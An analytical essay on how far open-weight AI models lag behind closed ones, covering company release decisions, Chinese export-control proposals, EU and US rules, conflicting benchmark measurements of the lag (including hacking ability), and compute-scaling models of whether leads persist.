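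Companies' safety reasons for withholding models are hard for outsiders to check, because a company that wants to protect its revenue also has good reason to cite safety. A better test of a company's conviction is whether it keeps publishing models when doing so is no longer profitable.

### Has conviction outlasted a change of interest?

Meta is the clearest case of a company changing course. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg also wrote that publishing AI models did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to them was not its business. Meta's Llama 4, published in 2025, fell short of expectations. Press reports then said people inside the company had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed one. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available through an API (a service that other companies' programs send requests to).

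The arguments about privacy and scrutiny applied to Muse Spark just as they had to Llama, but Meta now had a model close to the frontier. Meta said it planned to offer open versions eventually. In August 2026 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. Meta still releases open models, but it no longer publishes the weights of its best models by default.

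Baidu's chief executive had been among the strongest defenders of closed models in China, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Ho notes that Baidu named DeepSeek's success as one reason. Once a free model was as good as Baidu's own, the company had little left to protect by keeping its weights private. Moonshot may have responded to the same pressure. The earliest open release that Meinhardt and colleagues list for it dates from February 2025, a month after DeepSeek-R1.

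OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It gave up little by doing so, since it kept the much better GPT-5 closed. Alibaba has likewise long published the weights of some Qwen models and withheld others. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, although it scored about the same as a Qwen model whose weights Alibaba had published two months earlier. By November 2026, Alibaba had also introduced the latest version of its flagship without the weights. Mistral kept its first Large model closed in February 2024 but published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

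DeepSeek is the best candidate for a developer that has kept releasing open models out of conviction. After R1 made it famous, it could have charged for a closed successor, but it released V3.2 and V4 openly. However, its interests may not have changed much, so it may have had little reason to stop. The hedge fund High-Flyer finances DeepSeek, which makes it less dependent on sales than its rivals, and it built its reputation on open models.

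Moonshot published K3 when it was selling subscriptions faster than it could serve them. Letting others serve the model was less of a sacrifice than it seems, because Moonshot had too few chips for its own customers. Z.ai also continues to publish its models, and its agreements with cloud providers give it a financial interest in doing so.

No leading developer has clearly kept publishing its best models after its commercial interest turned against it. Research institutes such as Ai2 publish out of conviction, but they don't have the compute to set the lag. The real test would come if an open developer took the overall lead and had the chips to serve its own customers. Until then, commercial interest seems to be the better predictor of what companies will do, and conviction probably affects mainly how soon they change course.

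### China's support for open models, and its limits

When one company stops releasing open models, others can take its place. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful ones. But a government can stop all the organisations in its country at once. The Chinese government matters most, because in December 2025 Chinese companies had made all but two of the 25 highest-rated open models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. The exceptions were Mistral Large 3 and gpt-oss-120b.

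China has promoted open-source technology since at least its 2017 AI plan. A more recent policy encourages universities to count open-source contributions when they assess researchers, and some local governments fund open projects. In its diplomacy, Beijing contrasts its openness with American export controls. But the state has supported developers mostly by creating favourable conditions rather than paying them directly, and DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no state help.

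In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign of an imminent policy change, but thought a serious incident or security threat could quickly bring one. By July 2026, officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had strengthened Beijing's wish to protect its own. In *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported that policy analysts were warning that tighter rules might be close, because open models such as GLM-5.2 were approaching the frontier.

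Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees. He points out that Xi's next point in the speech was about security and control, and that Chinese regulations give development and security equal weight. He thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

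On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export controls. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the terms. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
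- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top 10 in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Kimi K3 meets the second condition with its 2.8 trillion parameters, but its final run used only a fifth of the compute threshold, according to the rough estimate given earlier. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* names Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as another model of that size. The condition about rankings targets the kind of model that sets the lag.

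The draft exempts technology that is already public, including technology published by its developer. That clearly protects existing open models. It is less clear whether the exemption covers the first release of a new model, which isn't public until then. The commerce ministry separately lists open-sourced technology among the cases that may qualify for automatic authorisation. If a first release counts as an export, a developer would need permission that officials normally grant but could refuse. Thorbecke similarly concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't shutting off open models now but is making clear that it can.

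One part of the package, a requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies, took effect on 16 October. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) says that this covers licensing model weights for use abroad, and that companies can't yet rely on the easier terms proposed for open source. An open licence also permits use abroad, so developers may have to register before they publish a covered model, though Akin considers the scope of the duty unsettled. The consultation closed on 15 November, and in early December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

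The draft would also count installing a restricted model on computers abroad as an export, but foreign customers could use the model through an app or API without an export licence. This gives Chinese companies another reason to keep their best models closed. It may have influenced Alibaba's decision to withhold its latest flagship, but Alibaba had been withholding some models for more than a year before the draft appeared.

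The effect on the lag depends on how officials use these powers. Automatic authorisation would add almost nothing. A two-month review would add two months to the hold-back time, and so to the lag. Under a ban, models that people had already downloaded would remain available, so the open record would stay where it was. The lag would grow by about a month every month until a developer outside China published something better. Few of the best open models come from other countries, so that could take a long time unless a company with Meta's resources decided to publish its best model.

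### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, with lighter duties for open models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Developers of models above that threshold have additional duties, such as testing the models and reducing the risks, whether the models are open or closed. By the estimates given earlier, Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold and DeepSeek's V4-Pro is just below it.

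A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 advises developers on how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code places more emphasis on safeguards and documentation before an open model's release because developers can't easily monitor it afterwards. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code. These duties take time and money, but closed developers have them too, so the duties probably have little effect on the lag.

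The United States had no binding rules on publishing weights when Özcan and colleagues surveyed the law in July 2025. President Trump had withdrawn his predecessor's reporting requirements for advanced AI, and a senior White House adviser had spoken in favour of American leadership in open models. Such encouragement could shorten the lag more than any help for existing open developers, because the American companies that now keep their best models closed have far more compute. But it would have to outweigh the revenue these companies would lose by releasing those models.

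American policy towards Chinese models may work in the opposite direction. American officials have threatened to investigate Chinese developers over distillation and impose sanctions on them. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, opposes this and says that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to a translation by the newsletter Sinocism. The ministry is not a neutral source, but many American companies do use these models and would have to pay more without them.

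Sanctions could cost Moonshot and Z.ai their income from American cloud providers, leaving them less money for their next models. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would not delay their release or delete existing copies. American companies that obeyed the ban would have to wait for an open model from elsewhere, while hackers could keep using the Chinese ones.

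## Is the lag growing or shrinking?

A growing lag would support explanations based on cost and feedback from use, while a shrinking one would support explanations based on the spread of knowledge. Either trend would be limited evidence, because the lag also shortens when everyone's effective compute grows faster, and one company's decision about whether to release its weights can lengthen or shorten it by months.

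Some measurements published in 2026 show the lag growing, and others show it shrinking. The results differ mostly because the comparisons use different tests, models and start dates.

### Catching up with the first model of each era

SemiAnalysis finds the steepest fall in the lag. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because older ones have saturated. The first era's benchmarks cover school mathematics, short programming problems and general knowledge, and the reasoning era's cover competition mathematics and very hard academic questions. The current era's benchmarks test models as agents, for example in repairing software or searching the web. The best result of an era counts as 100, and a model's composite score is a plain average over the benchmarks. They then measure how long open models took to match the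 closed model that began each era.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May version (May 2025) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months |

The 17 months start from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023. Each catch-up took roughly half as long as the one before. At 15-fold annual growth, a fall from 8.5 to 4.8 months would mean the leader's advantage in effective compute shrank from about sevenfold to threefold. Faster growth alone can't plausibly explain the fall, since effective compute would have to grow about 120-fold a year. If the measurement is right, followers have become much better at learning from leaders.

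But the trend depends on three pairs of models, and other reasonable pairs weaken it. In the first era, DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o after seven and a half months, so choosing GPT-4o as the target would remove the fall in the lag between the first two eras. The 17 months also look too long, because on the ECI, DeepSeek-V2 had matched GPT-4, a better model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, two months before Llama 3.1-405B came out.

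In the agentic era, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 just 17 days after Opus 4.5 came out, and it scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests. GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 six months later. Cloutier and colleagues start the era with Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent. That is a fair reason, but Opus 4.5 is level with GPT-5 on the ECI, and GPT-5 was already available in August 2025. No open model passed GPT-5 for 8.4 months.

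The figure for the reasoning era is twice the 4.3 months given earlier for o1-preview and R1, which was based on scores on individual benchmarks. On a composite, the open model catches up only when its average score does, and R1's average was still 12.1 points short. It is also unclear whether the closed model's score belongs to o1-preview or the full o1. Cloutier and colleagues measure the lag from the release of o1-preview but describe the tests as a measure of o1. If the score belongs to the full o1, released in December 2024, then the May version of R1 took only 5.3 months to catch up, and the lag hardly fell between the second and third eras.

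### Counting level by level

The most detailed case for a growing lag comes from a 2026 comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The analysts divided each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the lag at each level. This gave about 110 gaps, each dated by the release of the open model that closed it.

The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. It was shortest in both groups around January 2025 and has grown since. The two groups share no benchmarks, so the common pattern is some evidence that the growth is real.

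January 2025 is an awkward starting point, though, because DeepSeek released R1 that month and the lag was at its lowest in the series, so it could only rise from there. yaroslavvb finds almost the opposite pattern on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, using the 23 open models that beat every earlier open model on it. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, only weeks before R1, and fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026.

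That peak is doubtful too. The index consists of tests that are hard for current models, and models from 2023 and 2024 score so low on them that their ranking is noisy. The index puts DeepSeek-V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, while SemiAnalysis puts DeepSeek-V3 close to GPT-4o, released in May. By the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 was better than any closed model released before September, which makes the lag only 3.5 months.

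Counting level by level also tends to give longer lags than comparing the best models directly, because an open model that jumps several levels at once closes old gaps along with recent ones. For example, Kimi K2.5 added a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, although the analysts did not think it was that far behind overall. The method still allows a fair comparison over time because it treats early and late models alike.

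### Moving scales and a fixed one

Artificial Analysis changes its index as old tests saturate, and a change in the index can look like a change in the models. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that the best open models of April scored 54, six points below GPT-5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, so the gap had apparently tripled to 18 points.

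But Kimi K2.6 was one of the April leaders, and its much newer successor scores seven points lower, so the scale must have changed. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models do slightly worse on the added tests, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. That is a real weakness, but the April figure didn't include it in the same way.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) avoids this problem by using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. He reports the backward-looking lag as of the day an open model's weights became public.

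| Open model | Weights published | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

These figures show no growth in the lag, except for Ergo, which was not the leading open model. But they measure the lag on release day, when it is lowest. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its lag had risen from 64 days to 93. Ergo is the best American open model, so without the Chinese developers the lag would have been almost six months.

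Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag will reach as much as nine months, up from the three to six that Mozilla estimated in September. It cites tighter American rules on renting chips in Asia and better defences against distillation. Both causes are plausible, but Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too early to show the full effect of either.

### Hacking ability

Two organisations have separately measured the lag in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports results on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. The tasks range from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that need ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI places DeepSeek V4-Pro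 level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads AISI's chart as putting V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which could mean a lag of more than eight months.

When AISI includes a longer simulated attack, it estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. This is probably the best evidence that the lag has shrunk since early 2025, because the same evaluator tested both groups. But the two ranges overlap, and AISI has published few details of the earlier tests. The new estimate also comes just after an unusually large jump in April 2026, when the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far surpassed earlier models. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will follow.

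In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, which is based on a version of the ECI for hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores highest among open models on that index. The 6-7 month lag is longer than the four months AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but within AISI's overall range. Because the tests differ, the two results don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models.

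Z.ai's own results look very different. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One narrow test can easily differ from a broad index. Safeguards may also have lowered the closed models' scores, because if Z.ai tested the public versions, any task they refused would have counted as a failure. On ExploitBench, which requires turning a flaw into a working attack, Z.ai itself ranked GLM-5.3 behind both.

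### Why private tests show a longer lag

The choice between the public and private benchmarks matters a great deal for the dispute about causes. At 15-fold annual growth, a lag of 8 to 10 months implies a six- to tenfold difference in computing power. The actual difference is close to that, so cost could explain nearly all of the lag. If the lag is only 4 to 6 months, followers must be making up much of the difference by other means.

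A single model's lag can depend on who measures it. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro matched closed models released about two months earlier. On a set of public and private benchmarks that CAISI had chosen beforehand, it matched GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. This table shows other models whose lags, in months, also differ widely between evaluators.

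| Open model | Artificial Analysis indexes | ECI | SemiAnalysis | CAISI | AISI (hacking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 7.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.2 | – | – | 8 | 5 or more |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | – | 6 | 6 | 4–7 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 1–2 | – | – |

**Faulty hosting** is the easiest explanation to check. People who run private tests often use copies of the models hosted by other companies, because they don't want to send their questions to DeepSeek or Moonshot. A badly configured copy can do worse than the original. CAISI ran V4-Pro on servers it controlled and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. CAISI still found V4-Pro to be eight months behind, so faulty hosting is not the main reason in this case. Settings do affect scores, though. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's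 mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

**Leaked questions** would help open models on public tests if their developers didn't remove the questions from the training data. But Cloutier and colleagues favoured newer benchmarks for the agentic era to limit memorisation, and open models still caught up quickly. Leaks can also help closed models. Testing a closed model on private questions usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, as happens with ARC-AGI, and OpenAI has had access to questions from the private benchmark FrontierMath. If this raised the closed models' scores, the lag measured on private benchmarks overstates the real one.

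Developers can **train toward known tests** without having the questions, by building thousands of practice tasks that resemble a public benchmark. CAISI's two software tests seem to show the effect of this training. SWE-bench Verified, which is public, tests whether a model can fix reported faults in well-known programs, while PortBench, which is private, tests whether it can rewrite a program in another programming language.

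| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

Z.ai places GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scores far below the older Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scores almost the same as GLM-5.2 on both PortBench and the public SWE-bench. Either both companies train toward SWE-bench, or PortBench is better at separating the strongest models from the rest. The public mathematics tests offer a weak sign of training toward public tests, since V4-Pro beats GPT-5.4 mini by 3 to 7 points on them but by only 3 on PortBench.

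So some of the difference between public and private tests may come from what they measure. The 17-benchmark comparison can't separate the effect of keeping a test private from the effect of testing reasoning, because all three of its reasoning benchmarks were private.

**Uneven coverage** probably exaggerates the private lag as well. If nobody tests the first open model to reach a level, the lag is measured to a later one instead. The analysts left out gaps where they thought this had happened, mostly relying on Claude Opus 4.7's judgment. Some cases remain hard to settle. For example, CAISI measured V4-Pro at 46% on ARC-AGI-2, which would put it roughly five months behind the closed models of November 2025, but CAISI averages scores differently from the test's owner, so its result doesn't fit into the same series. The first model to pass a level has also often had a lucky run, and the side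 with more models tested, usually the closed one, has more chances of getting one.

Hosting, exposed questions and missing models all tend to make the lag on private tests look too long, while training toward benchmarks makes the lag on public tests look too short. The true lag in general ability is probably between the two. CAISI's estimates of eight months for V4-Pro and six for GLM-5.2 may be the best guide, since it hosted both models itself and used both private and public tests. The fall from eight months to six isn't good evidence of a trend, because ARC-AGI-2 made up a fifth of V4-Pro's overall result and CAISI didn't use it for GLM-5.2.

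### Long tasks and real work

Most benchmarks consist of short tasks. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but in this attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in hacking.

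On long tasks, a small difference in reliability per step can become a large difference in overall success rate. A model that completes each step 98% of the time gets through 32 steps in 52% of attempts, while one that completes each step 95% of the time does so in only 19%. GLM-5.2 seems to have failed differently. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, possibly because of a single obstacle it could not get past. AISI says the results don't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. It gives this result less weight than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks.

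A newer test found a fairly small difference. The-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that the testing company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. The models were following multi-step instructions, which may take less planning than AISI's attack. The eight-point difference also can't be converted directly into a lag in months.

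AISI gives each model the same number of tokens, not the same amount of money. At the developers' prices, a full run of "The Last Ones" costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so one attempt with Opus 4.5 costs about as much as 70 with V4-Pro. Where a single success is enough, as in some kinds of hacking, the practical lag may be much shorter than AISI's figure. Extra attempts are less useful if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

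Benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are in everyday work. SemiAnalysis prefers Fable 5 to Kimi K3, even though K3's composite score may be higher. Similarly, among closed models, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on the firm's tests but was not better to use, partly because Anthropic had built better software around its model. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that K3 is about six months behind, and at least four. He thinks it does better on benchmarks than in practice, and notes that its published scores come from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than Fable or Sol in similar tests.

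No one has directly measured the lag in real work. That would take many people doing the same jobs with open and closed models, and someone to judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Even then, an average lag wouldn't show whether an open model is good enough for a particular job. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

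### What holds under every method

In every independent measurement from 2026, open models lag behind closed ones by less than a year. The shortest lag is the month or two that Kimi K3 took to pass Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, and the longest is 8 to 10 months, on private benchmarks. The lag tends to be longer on tests that outsiders choose than on those that developers choose to report, as it was for V4-Pro and both GLM models.

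The lag has probably shrunk since 2023. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, longer than any of these recent lags. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also concluded from outside data that the gap had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. But much of the narrowing had happened by January 2025, when R1 came out 4.3 months behind.

Whether the lag has grown or shrunk since R1 depends on how it is measured. In the earlier example of feedback, the lag grows by two months a year, so it would have reached about eight months by November 2026. Private benchmarks had already shown a lag that long months earlier, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two months behind on Raschka's fixed scale. The trend since R1 is therefore too uncertain to decide between the explanations, though a lag growing much faster than in this example would probably have shown up on every scale by now.

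## Do larger budgets buy a lasting lead?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared training compute with scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. This tests the effect of budgets more directly than the trend in the lag does. They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They also find that the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold among major developers. A large budget therefore seems to determine who leads, but others can later reach the same level with much less compute.

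Their regression predicts each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, where $y_i$ is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. $C_i$ is the model's training compute. The term $\delta_t$ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it measures progress that developers share. The term $\nu_j$ measures how much more developer $j$ gets out of the same compute than small developers do, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the variation between individual models that the other terms don't explain. Mertens and colleagues estimate $\beta_c$ at 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score 69% with ten times the compute.

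Dividing any of the other terms by $\beta_c$ converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or a little over threefold a year. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times. The estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, but is so uncertain that OpenAI may have had no advantage.

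The next table splits two changes into these components, in log-odds. One is the rise in the best score in the data, from 30% to 85%. The other is the drop in the size of the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%.

| Component | Best model (Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5) | Smallest model above 15% (Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
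| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the top, compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, which more than accounts for the improvement. At the 15% level, shared and proprietary methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute. With small developers included, the cut was nearly 8,000-fold. These cuts may be overstated, because a small model's compute figure leaves out the compute used by any larger model that helped train it.

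### How firm is the 80–90%?

The figure for the frontier depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the figure for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, compute would contribute 2.2 log-odds instead of 2.9, which is still most of the 2.5 total.

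The return on compute also seems to fall as models get larger. When Mertens and colleagues run the regression on only the larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.47 log-odds, compared with 1.10 for the smaller models. At the lower rate, compute would explain about two-thirds of the improvement at the frontier, or half if GPT-4.5 also used no more compute than Grok 4. This estimate rests on only 61 models, but it suggests that 80–90% is at the upper end of the plausible range.

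Llama 2 70B is also an odd starting point for the frontier, since OpenAI released GPT-4, a much better model, in the same period. On the outside estimate, GPT-4.5 used about 190 times as much compute as GPT-4, compared with 5,000 times as much as Llama 2.

The biggest omission in the analysis by Mertens and colleagues is reasoning models. They left out ten, including o1, because their data don't include the compute that such models use while answering. When these models are included, training compute explains less of the progress at the frontier, though compute remains the largest factor. The data also end in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, so they cover little of the period in which reasoning models became standard. Results are similar on a second benchmark, of difficult mathematics problems, where compute explains about three-quarters of the best scores.

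Prices show a similar division between the top and the rest. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of running models on GPQA Diamond. As of November 2025, open models gave the best results on low and medium budgets, while closed models mostly held the top scores. The cost of running the best models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. A developer therefore has to keep spending more to stay at the top.

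### The case that followers converge with leaders

Mertens and colleagues explain who leads at a given time, but not whether the lead will still matter ten years later. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the lead will eventually stop mattering, even if the leader's budget grows exponentially and the follower's stays constant.

In one analysis, a leader's training budget grows 3.6-fold each year, while a "meek" developer always spends $1,000. The meek developer's effective compute still grows about fourfold a year, because each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing every year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. The leader's effective compute grows 14-fold. According to Epoch AI, most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from higher spending, so a developer on a fixed budget misses most of that growth.

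Gundlach and colleagues then apply a scaling law for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

No model can get below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Both developers approach that floor, the leader sooner, and the difference between them eventually disappears. It grows at first, though. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor $G$ each year, the follower's by $g$, and the exponent is $\alpha$, the difference peaks after

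$$T = \frac{\ln(\ln G / \ln g)}{\alpha\,(\ln G - \ln g)}$$

years. With the figures above, $T$ is 3.3 years, counted from the time when the follower's budget was enough for a leading model. An older scaling law with a smaller exponent puts the peak at about ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues consider the evidence from real models inconclusive. On MMLU-Pro, the best models at a fixed low price have moved closer to the best models overall. But the gap between small models and the best ones, using size as a rough stand-in for training compute, seems constant or growing.

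They also doubt that the theory covers newer training methods. The scaling law describes models learning to imitate a fixed body of human text, which contains only so much to learn. Reinforcement learning can teach a model skills that the text doesn't contain, so the leader may not be approaching a limit.

The theory is too pessimistic about open developers in one way. The meek developer in the theory has a fixed budget, but Moonshot's has grown quickly. If even a developer on a fixed budget eventually converges, Moonshot should do so sooner.

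### Measures with and without a ceiling

A year later, all three of these researchers helped to revise the theory. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures performance. They write performance as a function $P(C)$ of effective compute, which must be smooth and must never fall as compute rises. They call a measure "meek" if

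$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

for every starting level $C_0 > 0$ and all growth factors $b > a > 1$. In words, a leader growing by a factor of $b$ each year ends up with no advantage over a follower growing by $a$. Any other measure is "mighty".

"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" proves that the leader's advantage eventually shrinks on any measure with a ceiling. The leader's score can't pass the ceiling, and the follower's score keeps rising towards it.

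A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, that is, if $P(C)/\log\log C$ tends to zero. This result assumes that the slope of $P$ against $\log\log C$ eventually only rises or only falls. The double logarithm is the boundary because a budget that starts at $C_0$ and grows $b$-fold a year has a logarithm of roughly $t \log b$ after $t$ years, for large $t$. The leader's logarithm is then a fixed multiple of the follower's, and taking the logarithm again turns that multiple into a fixed difference. If the leader grows 15-fold a year and the follower fourfold, the difference is 0.67.

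| Measure | Ceiling | Long-run gap at 15-fold and fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - C^{-0.154}$ | yes | closes |
| $\sqrt{\log\log C}$ | no | closes very slowly |
| $\log\log C$ | no | settles at 0.67 |
| $\log C$ | no | grows by 1.3 a year |
| $C^{0.154}$ | no | grows faster and faster |

In practice, the main question is whether a measure has a ceiling, because almost nothing people care about grows as slowly as $\log\log C$. Raising compute from 10²⁰ to 10³⁰ FLOP increases $\log\log C$ only from 3.8 to 4.2.

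The results also hold if effective compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, such as $t^3$ for the leader and $t^2$ for the follower, though convergence then takes longer. Secret methods would slow the follower, but it would still converge with the leader on a measure with a ceiling as long as its effective compute keeps growing exponentially or as a power of time.

Whether a larger budget buys a lasting lead can depend on small changes in the measure. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it is "meek", meaning that a lead in it eventually shrinks. But a user may care about how many tasks the model completes between failures, and that number has no limit. ECI is "mighty", meaning that a lead in it can last, because it rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, even though the benchmarks it is built from all have ceilings.

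### A shrinking score gap with a growing lag

Suppose that a model's remaining error is proportional to $C^{-0.154}$, where $C$ is effective compute. Halving the error then takes about 90 times as much compute, as Fogelson and colleagues estimate. Two developers start with the same error, set to 1. The follower's effective compute grows fourfold a year, while the leader's grows 15-fold.

| Years | Follower's error | Leader's error | Error gap | Follower's error ÷ leader's | Lag in months |
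|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 2.8 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 7.7 | 59 |

The lag grows by nearly six months every year, even though the follower would seem to be catching up on a benchmark after the third year. After $t$ years, the follower has $4^t$ times its original effective compute. The leader had that much after $t \ln 4/\ln 15$, or $0.51t$, years, so the lag is the remaining $0.49t$ years.

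This is the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, grows almost twice as fast, by more than 11 months a year. After three years, it is almost three years long.

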